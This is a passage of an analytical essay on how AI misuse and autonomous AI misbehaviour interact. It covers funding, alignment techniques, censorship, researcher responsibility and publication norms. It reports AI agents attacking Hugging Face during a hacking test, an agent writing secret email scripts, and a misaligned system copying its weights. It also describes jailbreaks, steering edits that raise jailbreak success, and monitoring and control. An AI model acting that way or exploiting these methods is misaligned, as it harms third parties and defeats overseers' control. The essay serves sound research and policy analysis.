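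Funding is no easier to divide between the two risks. In 2025 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in technical AI safety grants, on topics including both jailbreaks and misalignment. DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered almost $30 million in prizes for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. That money helps defend against both criminals and rogue AI agents, but an analyst who counted only grants labelled "AI safety" would leave it out and make misuse look more neglected than it is.

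The claim that misbehaviour is more neglected may still be true, but it rests more on judgement about which work is useful than on any count of papers or dollars. A better estimate would count the hours individual researchers spend on each risk, with a separate category for work that helps with both.

### Whether talk of rogue AI is a distraction

Some critics think that warnings about rogue AI draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. O'Donovan and colleagues, for instance, write that the field of AI safety has prioritised speculative, long-term risks over more immediate ones. If these critics are right, putting autonomous misbehaviour first takes attention away from present harm even before anyone reassigns researchers or funding.

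The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis later. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

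Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harm. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, whatever they had read. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that fear of one danger reduces fear of another. The surveys of researchers also suggest this. Existential risk was prominent in the media by the summer of 2024, yet few of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named it as their main worry.

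However, the experiments measured concern shortly after people had read a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The headlines also contrasted immediate harm with existential risk, which is not the same as contrasting misuse with misbehaviour. A biased hiring program does immediate harm without anyone misusing it, and a terrorist who used AI to engineer a virus might threaten humanity's existence.

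More importantly, people can worry about two things at once, but a funder cannot spend the same dollar twice. Suppose a foundation gives $5 million a year to research on misuse and $5 million to research on misbehaviour. Alarming news about rogue AI could affect its grants in at least two ways:

| | Misuse | Misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
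| The budget stays the same | $3 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| The budget grows | $6 million | $10 million | $16 million |

If the budget stays the same, research on misuse loses $2 million, and the critics are right about this foundation. If the budget grows, research on misuse gets $1 million more, even though its share falls. The public might be equally worried about immediate harm in both cases, so Hoes and Gilardi's result cannot show which case is more common.

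Distraction could also work in the other direction, since a foundation might move money from alignment to misuse after a large fraud or a cyberattack on a hospital. Testing either claim would mean comparing the news over several years with what the same funders gave to each kind of work. The extinction statement of May 2023 and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be good events to compare, because both drew sudden attention to dangers from AI.

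## Whether work on one risk reduces or raises the other

Moving a grant from misuse to alignment leaves less money for preventing misuse. If the alignment research succeeds, AI systems will also follow instructions more faithfully, including those of criminals and dictators. Work against misuse can have side effects too, and some of the 2026 incidents may be examples.

### An obedient system and the people it obeys

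Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma: an AGI whose goals differ from its developers' may take control from people, but if it does what its controllers want, they can use it to dominate everyone else. Misuse on that scale seems to require alignment, because a would-be dictator cannot carry out a long plan with a system that pursues other goals.

Earlier writers thought the second half of the dilemma, that alignment raises the risk of misuse, followed from the meaning of "aligned", since an aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, partly because the danger depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system that shares only a general's goals may help him stage a coup, whereas one that shares the goals of every being whose interests matter morally leaves nobody outside the group to harm. This shows that the risk doesn't follow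 from the definition alone, but not how to prevent misuse in practice. People's goals conflict, and whoever decides how the system weighs them has some of the same power as the general.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might share its controllers' goals closely enough not to overthrow them, but not closely enough to run a coup for them. In a worse case, a system might obey long enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still be likely to seize power later.

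Both risks also depend on whether a system's alignment is static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its controllers' current goals, while a dynamically aligned one adapts as those goals change. A thief or new owner would find a dynamically aligned system easier to misuse, but a statically aligned one may become misaligned as people's goals change.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment does not necessarily increase misuse, and that whether it does in practice is an empirical question. They therefore look at the techniques developers use.

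### Three techniques and the access they require

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The second model then scores the first one's answers during further training. Companies use this method to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also benefit someone planning a poisoning, because they make the model's instructions more useful to him if he gets past the harmlessness training. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past that training, requires only a customer's access. Training the model towards harm requires the weights, or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. Even a little fine-tuning can undo safety training.

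Constitutional AI replaces human judgements of harmlessness with the model's own. Developers write a list of principles, and the model criticises and revises its answers to fit them. It then trains on the revisions, and later on its own comparisons between answers. In one example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a user wanted to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first recommended taking small items at busy times, but in its revised answer it called theft unethical and suggested food banks. Someone with the weights could presumably write opposite principles and train the model to prefer the first answer.

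Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their methods "make it easier to train pernicious systems". They thought the revision stage might be especially easy to use, because it does not need an efficient reinforcement learning set-up. They also warned that developers who need less human feedback might release systems that people have barely observed, which could increase autonomous misbehaviour as well. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), which describes a newer way to train models to follow detailed instructions, similarly acknowledges that the method could strengthen compliance with harmful instructions.

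The third technique edits a model's internal representations while it runs. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers run the model on pairs of examples that differ only in whether they show a trait, such as flattery. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction for that trait, which the researchers can add to the model's activations later:

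**edited activation = original activation + m × trait direction**

A positive m strengthens the trait and a negative m weakens it, so the same edit can make a model more honest or more deceptive. The edit requires access to the model's activations, which the developer of a closed model has but its customers do not. Anyone can edit a model with open weights, and anyone who steals a closed model's weights can use all three techniques as its developer would.

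Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the matter speculative. Their argument is strongest when applied to alignment research as a whole, because without any of it hardly anyone could use a powerful model to carry out a complicated plan. It is weaker when applied to one additional researcher. Companies already pay people to make models follow instructions, so an academic who refuses to help will not stop criminals from getting a model that does so.

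Some alignment research gives people little new power to steer a system. A detector for hidden goals, for example, could warn a developer about a takeover without making the model any more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want more research of this general kind, which they call "worst-case AI safety". It aims to prevent takeover without giving anyone fine control over what a system does.

### What experiments have measured

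The best measurements so far come from editing models' internal representations. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) edited six open models for traits with no obvious connection to refusing harmful requests. They then sent the models harmful requests, some with simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, the share of requests that succeeded rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. One model answered 4% of the harmful requests before editing and 42% after an edit that strengthened "self-awareness". Adding a simple jailbreak raised this to 80%.

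Work on alignment could therefore reduce or raise the risk of misuse, depending on the trait. Strengthening flattery generally made the models easier to misuse, so a developer who reduces flattery may lower both risks. But strengthening the models' readiness to coordinate with other AI systems made them harder to misuse. If the reverse also holds, a developer who suppresses this trait to keep AI systems from conspiring would make the model easier to misuse.

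Li and colleagues trace these side effects to an overlap between the edits and the direction in a model's activations that makes it refuse. In the five larger models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between traits under one type of jailbreak. Removing the overlapping part of each edit typically reduced the side effects by 15 to 25%. Better engineering can therefore reduce the conflict, but this correction left most of it in place.

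The models were fairly small, and one dates from 2023. A criminal with the weights could also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning instead. The results are more worrying for developers who edit their own models without checking what else has changed. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a case in which developers edit a model to refuse fewer innocent requests and unintentionally make it easier to jailbreak.

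Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible system is safer if its goals are wrong, but whoever can correct it can also redirect it to harmful ends. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes giving a system goals that lead it to accept changes only through designated channels. At each step, the system aims for the reward it would expect if it could block changes at no cost. Since that reward is calculated as if the changes were already blocked, the system gains nothing by resisting them. The method worked in simple simulated worlds and with language models that were given it as written instructions. It might stop a customer from redirecting the system with a clever prompt, but not a coup plotter who controls the designated channel.

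Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, tested whether models that people can stop are also models that people can exploit. They offered 12 models imaginary marshmallows over 15 rounds, in two versions of a game:

- **Exploitation:** the model could take one marshmallow at any time or receive two by waiting until the end. The user ordered it to take one.
- **Stopping:** the model could start collecting one marshmallow per round at any time, for up to 15 in total, or receive three by waiting until the end. The user ordered it to wait.

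Seven models mostly obeyed both orders, which made them stoppable but exploitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly resisted both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the order to take but accepted the order to wait in all 20 trials of each game. The remaining model appears to have misunderstood the last round. Bühler and colleagues suspect that developers can make a model stoppable without making it exploitable, because Opus 4.7 accepted the order to wait and Opus 4.6 almost never did.

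That would be good news, but the experiment does not quite establish it. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 waited in every trial of both games, as would a model that always waits regardless of what the user orders. Trials without any order would separate the two explanations. The stakes were also imaginary and nobody else stood to lose anything, so a model that waited in these games might still help to write ransomware.

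### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that people are already misusing alignment methods. The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, because they work whatever the forbidden subject is. Ball and Hackemann worry mainly about governments and the companies that train the models. These can intervene at three stages:

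| Stage | What a censor does | What the censor needs | Reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Removes unwanted facts from the training text | Control of the whole training process, at great expense | Chinese companies filter out text that conflicts with "core socialist values" |
| After training | Trains the model to give approved answers and refuse others | The weights and a moderate budget | China's regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them political |
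| In use | Adds hidden instructions or blocks finished answers | Control of the running system, at little cost | A Chinese model, Yi-large, replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

Censorship has the deepest effect at the earliest stage, when it limits the text available for training, because a model cannot repeat a fact it has never encountered. Censorship at this stage can also affect other developers' models. Some Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence on the training text.

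Elon Musk's changes to Grok, his company's chatbot, show that private owners can do the same. After he publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked, the model shifted towards his political views, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler. If nobody at the company wanted that, Musk's attempt to control the model caused autonomous misbehaviour.

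This is good evidence that governments and owners control what models say, but weaker evidence that alignment research gave them that control. Lists of forbidden words are much older than chatbots, and writing hidden instructions takes almost no expertise. A government can also ban a foreign model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Alignment research probably adds most at the second stage, where it lets a government keep a capable chatbot that avoids chosen subjects.

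Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue. They cite reports of people driven to suicide after using chatbots with faulty alignment or none, and expect criminals and terrorists would find models without safeguards much easier to use. They also think alignment will matter more as AI systems act with less human oversight. Instead of a halt, they want outside audits, competition between models and better tests for censorship.

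Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces misuse by its customers, but the same methods let its owner do more with it. Whether alignment raises the overall risk of misuse therefore depends on whether the model's owner or its customers are more dangerous.

### When work against misuse causes misbehaviour

Researchers have paid less attention to how work on misuse affects the risk of autonomous misbehaviour, although the 2026 incidents provide possible examples. Tests of hacking ability help a developer judge how useful a model would be to criminals. One such test, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards, led to the best-known case of autonomous misbehaviour, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Better isolation would have let OpenAI run the same test safely.

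The agent that wrote the secret email scripts may be another example. OpenAI suspects that training against prompt injections, which is a defence against misuse, caused this behaviour. Confirming that would require experiments with and without the training.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a more general conflict. An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would be hard for a thief to redirect, but its developers might find it equally hard to correct if they had got another of its goals wrong. Making a system less able to act on its own would reduce the risk of takeover but also remove any resistance it might offer to a malicious user.

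Fear of misuse can also affect how fast a company works. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a company that mainly fears misuse and considers itself responsible has a reason to race, so that it can build a defensive AGI before others build a dangerous one. The post adds that for people who think alignment is hard, racing is one of the worst things a company can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect slower competition to reduce both risks. They are probably right if all developers slow down together. If only the most careful company slows down, people who fear misuse have more reason to object.

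### Work that helps with both

Some defences work against both people and AI systems, as Ngo's paired problems suggested. Protecting model weights is perhaps the clearest case. A thief who has the weights can remove every safeguard, and a misaligned system that copies its own weights to an outside computer can run where its developer cannot switch it off. The same security measures would hinder both, though even the NSA and Microsoft have had severe breaches. These measures also do not prevent misuse by the developer itself.

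Monitoring can stop an agent from entering a hospital's network whether a criminal sent it or it went there unprompted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider such control methods promising and suggest that knowing who is using which system would make them more effective against misuse. But a government can also use the same monitoring to search agents' activity for dissent.

Testing a model's capabilities before release helps with both risks, because a model that cannot break into a bank cannot do so for a criminal or on its own initiative. Tests of its safeguards are less general, because a model that refuses every dangerous request from a customer may still be easy for a thief to retrain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore want developers to assess misuse by a system's builders and by people who steal it, as well as by its users.

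They also favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unfamiliar or hostile inputs. A robust model resists jailbreaks, and the research does not directly give anyone new ways to change the model's goals. They admit that a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct. Ball and Hackemann discuss another disadvantage from a libertarian point of view. A jailbreak can help a citizen get round censorship, much as a VPN helps people reach blocked websites, so a more robust model helps its owner if the owner is the censor.

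### When alignment stops being worthwhile

A simple calculation shows when a technique is worth using even though it increases misuse. Let a be the chance that a very powerful system obeys its controllers. If it does not obey, t is the chance that it takes over. If it does obey, q is the chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Then

**total risk = (1 − a) × t + a × q**

Suppose that t is 40% and that a new alignment technique raises a from 50% to 80%. All of these numbers are invented.

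| Chance q that someone misuses an obedient system | Takeover risk | Misuse risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% → 8% | 5% → 8% | 25% → 16% |
| 40% | 20% → 8% | 20% → 32% | 40% → 40% |
| 60% | 20% → 8% | 30% → 48% | 50% → 56% |

The technique stops being worthwhile when q reaches 40%, the same as t. This threshold depends only on whether an obedient system is more dangerous than a disobedient one, not on how much the technique improves obedience.

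The two catastrophes may not be equally bad. If misuse would do half as much harm as a takeover, the technique is worthwhile as long as q is below 80%. If misuse would do twice as much harm, perhaps because a dictator would keep people alive in misery, the limit falls to 20%. The calculation also assumes that no system is partly obedient. A technique that made a system obedient enough to carry out one attack, but no less likely to take over, would only add to the risk.

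The value of q depends largely on how many people control such a system. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of misusing it, and one catastrophe is enough, q is about 18% with ten holders. With 26 holders it passes 40%, above which the technique does more harm than good. This ignores that some holders might use their systems to stop the others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social conditions affect the risk of misuse more than the risk of a sudden AI takeover, because society can limit who has access to a system and monitor what they do, but could do little about a system already powerful enough to take over.

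Work on misuse can therefore make alignment research more valuable. The technique reduces total risk by 6.5 percentage points when there are ten holders and by 11.4 when there is only one. Alignment research can also make work on misuse more valuable. Cutting the number of holders from ten to one reduces total risk by about 8 points if the system has a 50% chance of obeying, and by about 13 points if it has an 80% chance. A funder who expects alignment research to succeed therefore has more reason to pay for work against misuse.

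## What researchers owe, and the norms that ask it of them

A funder decides how much work on misuse gets done, while an individual researcher faces the narrower question of what to do when other people could misuse her own work. Suppose she has written a voice-cloning program that would be useful to a fraudster like the one who asked a father for bail money.

The argument that she shares responsibility for such fraud has three premises. She can foresee it, because criminals already clone voices. She contributes to it, because her program makes it easier. And she can reduce it with less effort than other people can. She could spend a week adding an inaudible watermark that lets telephone companies detect cloned speech, whereas without it millions of families would have to learn to distrust a familiar voice. The second premise distinguishes her from a newspaper reader, who can also foresee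 the fraud but has no part in it. The third is needed because nobody is obliged to take a precaution whose burden is greater than the harm it prevents.

A simple test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents:

**take the precaution if its cost < P × H × S**

P is the probability that someone misuses the program, H is the harm if they do, and S is the share of that harm the precaution prevents. Suppose P is 50%, H is $1 million and S is only 2%, because most fraudsters delete the watermark. The week's work then prevents an expected $10,000 of fraud, so she should do it if it costs her $3,000.

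### Three replies

Many researchers reply that someone else would publish the work anyway, which would make S close to zero. This is often true when only one researcher is considering keeping a result secret. If five teams are working on the same method and each has an independent 60% chance of publishing it this year, the chance that at least one does is 99%, or 97% if one team holds back. But if a shared norm lowered every team's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one publishes would fall to 41%. The reply is therefore not a good objection to a norm that most of the field follows.

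It is also weaker against precautions other than secrecy. Warning banks about a new kind of fraud helps no matter who publishes first. Making a tool less convenient can also help, even when the idea behind it is public. Videos made with face-swapping programs began to spread widely in late 2017, and after heavy media coverage, Reddit and other websites cracked down on people who discussed or shared the technique. Brundage and colleagues thought the crackdown had probably slowed the spread of deepfakes somewhat, at least among less sophisticated users.

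A second reply is that the wrong is the fraudster's alone. The fraudster alone is guilty of the fraud, and a court should not convict the author of the program. But one person's full responsibility does not rule out another's. If a pharmacist leaves the morphine cupboard open, the thief is fully guilty of theft, and the pharmacist should still have locked it. The reply succeeds when the maker has no easy safeguard to offer. The manufacturer of the car in the Charlottesville attack had no practical way to stop a driver who meant to kill, and the author of a general statistics library cannot keep fraudsters from using it.

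Researchers in basic science often say they cannot estimate P because nobody can predict the uses of their work. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox et al., 2021) answers that researchers already predict uses whenever they promise benefits, especially in grant applications. It adds that many harms were easy to foresee, such as the threat that self-driving cars pose to drivers' jobs. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not apply to researchers who promise no benefits.

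A researcher who proves a theorem about how quickly a training method converges can reasonably say she could not have predicted its misuse, because the theorem is no more closely connected with fraud than with medicine. That defence is much less convincing for voice cloning, since impersonation is one of the most obvious uses. A researcher who could not have foreseen a misuse when she published can still respond once it appears, for example by helping people detect it.

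### The 2018 recommendations

Brundage and colleagues asked researchers to accept this kind of responsibility in their 2018 report on malicious use, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. The 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both worked at OpenAI at the time and later helped to found Anthropic. They made four main recommendations:

| Recommendation | What had become of it by late 2026 |
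|---|---|
| Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers | Governments employ researchers to test models, as the UK does at its AI Security Institute |
| Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and alert the people concerned when they foresee harm | Major conferences ask authors to consider misuse, but there is little evidence that authors choose different projects |
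| The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of dual-use research, such as computer security | Developers widely use red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses |
| More kinds of people should take part in the discussion | Some conferences have ethics reviewers, but authors still come mostly from a few countries |

The first two recommendations were meant to break a vicious circle. Policymakers who do not understand the technology may write bad rules. Researchers may avoid discussing misuse because they fear that associating the field with it would damage the field's reputation, reduce its funding or bring premature regulation. Their silence leaves policymakers no better informed.

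Researchers have probably gone furthest in borrowing from computer security. This has also done some harm, since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with a test of hacking ability. How misuse influences researchers' choice of projects is the hardest to assess, because there is no paper to count when someone abandons a dangerous idea.

Brundage and colleagues also wanted a "culture of responsibility" and suggested four places to start: education, ethical statements and standards, protection for whistleblowers, and accounts of AI that balance optimism with attention to the risks. They offered these mainly as questions for further study. California has since passed a law that protects some whistleblowers at AI companies. The best evidence is about ethical statements, because one large conference required every author to write one.

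### How professional codes treat avoidable harm

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code requires members to avoid harm, including unintended harm. Those who cause unintended harm should undo or reduce it as far as they can, and those who build a system that harms people on purpose must ensure the harm is ethically justified. According to the code, when misuse is predictable, the best option may be not to build the system. This is close to the responsibility argument, because the duty depends on what a professional can foresee and prevent.

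The code has little force on its own. The ACM can expel a member, but people can do AI research without being members or holding any licence. The code matters more when a conference adopts it. Reviewers for FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, judge ethical concerns by the ACM code. ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, drafted its own code, *Ethics* (2026), in February 2026, which derives from the ACM's through two other codes.

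### From the 2018 proposal to the 2026 rules

Hecht and colleagues first published their proposal in 2018, through an ACM group for younger researchers. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that every paper discuss its likely harms as well as its benefits, with evidence for both. As a starting point, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

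They would still have published a paper that everyone agreed would do more harm than good. But they wanted universities to count a pattern of such projects against a researcher seeking a job, tenure or promotion, as universities already do with plagiarism. They were stricter about grant proposals, because they saw no reason for taxpayers to fund research that would hurt them. They also predicted that some authors would copy standard phrases, and thought even this would be better than silence.

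In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required a statement of "broader impact" in every paper. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the instructions were short. Authors had to cover the ethical aspects of their work and its future consequences for society, good and bad. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns.

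NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section a year later. Its organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over how to discuss the subject, and they replaced the section with a checklist. One item was whether the author had discussed any potential negative effects on society. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) repeat the warning from Hecht and colleagues' 2018 proposal that researchers can no longer assume their work will do more good than harm. NeurIPS also adopted a code of ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024).

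In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) keeps the checklist compulsory and the separate section optional. Under the code of ethics, authors should consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill people, and should release high-risk models only with safeguards. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics reviewers can only advise, but the programme chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases, and they can also withdraw a paper's published status later.

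These powers are mainly for emergencies. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) stresses that ethics review is not a punishment and that authors whose papers it rejected on ethical grounds received detailed guidance and an invitation to resubmit. It does not publicly label the papers that reviewers flag, which protects authors but prevents outsiders from checking individual decisions.

Other conferences have different rules. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, requires an impact statement, but under its 2026 guidelines, quoted by Ball and Hackemann, "a simple statement" will often suffice when the consequences are already well established for machine learning. The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference, requires authors to discuss ethical considerations under a separate heading, which NeurIPS required only for its 2020 conference.

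ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language processing, took its checklist largely from the 2021 NeurIPS one and expects authors to discuss effects on society. Under its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, an ethical issue is substantial if the work increases the risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. That standard helps catch unusually reckless projects but does little about dangers that the whole field has come to accept.

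### What the statements changed

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences, and half had no more than 138 words. They ranged from "Not applicable" to the 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model.

About 10% of papers in effect opted out, as the rules allowed for work with no particular use in view. The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers, roughly as one would expect from the argument that uses are unpredictable. But three in four theory papers still included some kind of statement, even if it was not always useful.

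Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 synonyms of "negative", and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Counting words is crude, because a sentence can contain "negative" without describing a harm. Still, one would expect this imbalance from authors who want reviewers to accept their papers. Ashurst and colleagues name this incentive as one of the main problems, though they also found some authors who had investigated possible harms thoroughly.

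The ethics reviews led to few rejections. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), NeurIPS sent its ethics advisers only the 13 papers that had both strong technical reviews and an ethical flag. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the statement or removed problematic data. At most nine of the 1,898 accepted papers had therefore gone through this process. It had a real effect on those few papers, since nobody can download removed data from its authors.

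None of this shows whether the requirement changed what people studied. Most authors presumably wrote their statements after finishing the research, and Ashurst and colleagues had no comparison group of authors who were exempt. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2023 interview study by Do and colleagues that suggests a small effect at best. The computer scientists interviewed agreed they should consider unintended consequences but rarely did, partly because academic culture rewards speed. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) lists further obstacles, including poor guidance, institutional pressure, and the biases of authors and reviewers.

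Writing about a risk is also easier than reducing it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examines 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, a subject where misuse is hard to overlook. Researchers recognised that their work was dual-use in 57% of the papers but reported concrete countermeasures in only 15%, and they released their code or prompts in half. On the most generous assumptions, which count every decision not to release code as a precaution against misuse, the share with some countermeasure rises to 70%. The true figure is probably between 15% and 70%, because researchers also keep code private for commercial reasons or because they never tidied it up.

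In the same set of papers, 91% of the research teams protected their own laboratory environment. They may have found this easier because they control the laboratory, or they may have cared more about an accident that people would blame them for.

### Biology after Asilomar

Biologists have faced a similar choice. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk.

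The agreement lasted partly because the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Universities that wanted the money had to set up committees to review experiments. A biologist who ignored the rules could lose her funding and endanger her university's.

However, the organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting is a better precedent for preventing accidents than for preventing misuse. Rules against misuse came later, mainly from governments. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, US law required background checks for people who work with certain pathogens. Federal funders later made universities review some experiments on dangerous pathogens for possible misuse. In May 2025 a presidential order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which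 makes organisms more harmful to study the threat, until officials had written a new policy.

Brundage and colleagues saw the debate among biologists over gain-of-function research as a healthy model for AI. But AI conferences have less power than biology's funders, who can stop a project before it begins. A conference sees the work only after it is finished, when the authors may already have put it online, as NeurIPS allows. The rest of biology's system would also be hard to apply to AI. Companies that pay for their own research do not need a grant, and 39% of the papers in Ashurst and colleagues' data had at least one author from industry. Training methods are also harder to inspect than a freezer full of viruses, because anyone who reads a paper can copy the method in it.

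Public funders could do more. If a research council asked applicants how they would limit misuse, the applicants would have to think about it while they could still change the project. Hecht and colleagues' proposal covered grants as well as papers, and the part on grants may be more useful for university research. For companies, the equivalent pressure would have to come from law, customers or their own staff.

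### A dual-use assessment for alignment papers

Alignment research can itself make misuse easier, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a new norm that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method would help irresponsible or malicious people misuse AI systems in dangerous ways.

Authors can complete the current checklist without considering this. For one item, they state whether they have described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a November paper that proposes a change to how developers train models on human preferences, answers "N/A" because it releases no new models or datasets. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) gives the same answer because it releases only code.

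Two papers are not a representative sample, and their authors may have considered misuse elsewhere. Both answers are also reasonable, because the item is worded to cover the models and data that authors release. The risk from an alignment technique lies instead in the method, which the paper explains to every reader. ACL Rolling Review's standard probably wouldn't cover this risk either, because making models follow instructions more faithfully is well within the norms of the field.

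A useful assessment would need to be more specific than the 2020 statements. Authors could identify who might misuse the method and whether those people would need a model's weights. They could also measure side effects, as Li and colleagues did when they tested whether editing a model for an unrelated trait made it answer harmful requests more often. Such a measurement is harder to replace with a stock phrase, and it might reveal a fault that authors could fix before publishing.

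Most authors might write one vague sentence and carry on as before. NeurIPS could test this, since it already runs randomised experiments on its review process. It could require the assessment from a random half of the authors who submit alignment papers, and compare how many in each half test their methods for misuse or add safeguards. If it told authors which half they were in months before the deadline, it could also learn whether the requirement changes the research itself.

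## What to publish, and who gets access

A researcher whose work could help criminals can describe a result without releasing the code, warn the people at risk before publishing, or give her model only to users she has checked. Each restriction also keeps knowledge from people who would use it to prevent harm, so the right choice depends on whether publication would help them more than it would help criminals.

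Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that attackers gain from a paper only if they could not have got the knowledge another way and are able to apply it. The people who gain most are therefore those who can use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. A government with its own AI laboratory learns little from a paper on voice cloning, and a petty fraudster may not understand it, but a programmer who works for a gang could turn it into a tool. If the researcher also released finished software, the petty fraudster could use it.

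Defenders also need to be able to apply what they read, and they need an effective remedy that people can adopt at a reasonable cost.

### Whether a fix exists

Someone who discovers a flaw in a web browser usually tells its maker privately, waits some weeks for a fix and then publishes. The fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with research that gives insight into how to make a dangerous virus. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so a paper about a new virus might help an attacker years before it helps anyone else.

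A simple measure of the danger is how long attackers can use the knowledge before a fix is in place:

**exposure = date of the fix − date when attackers can use the knowledge**

If the fix comes first, there is no exposure. The dates below are invented and are given in months from the discovery, over ten years.

| | Attackers ready | Fix in place | Exposure within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, published after a private warning | Month 3 | Month 2 | None |
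| Software flaw, published at once | Month 1 | Month 2 | 1 month |
| Software flaw, kept secret | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Virus without a remedy, published | Month 24 | Never | 96 months |
| Virus without a remedy, kept secret | Month 96 | Never | 24 months |

Secrecy makes the software flaw more dangerous because nobody starts fixing it until an attack reveals it, but it makes the virus much less dangerous because publication would only have made the attack happen sooner.

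Publishing habits from one field can therefore do harm in another. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete fix was to replace the locks by hand all over the world.

Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles the locks more than the browser. Fraud with a cloned voice works because people recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. A program that detects cloned speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls and handle false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, so a paper's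 scientific and economic benefits could still justify publishing it.

Their conclusion applies less well to AI systems that find software flaws. Such systems hardly existed in 2020. Defenders can repair those flaws in the usual way, as long as they do it as fast as AI finds them.

### GPT-2 in stages

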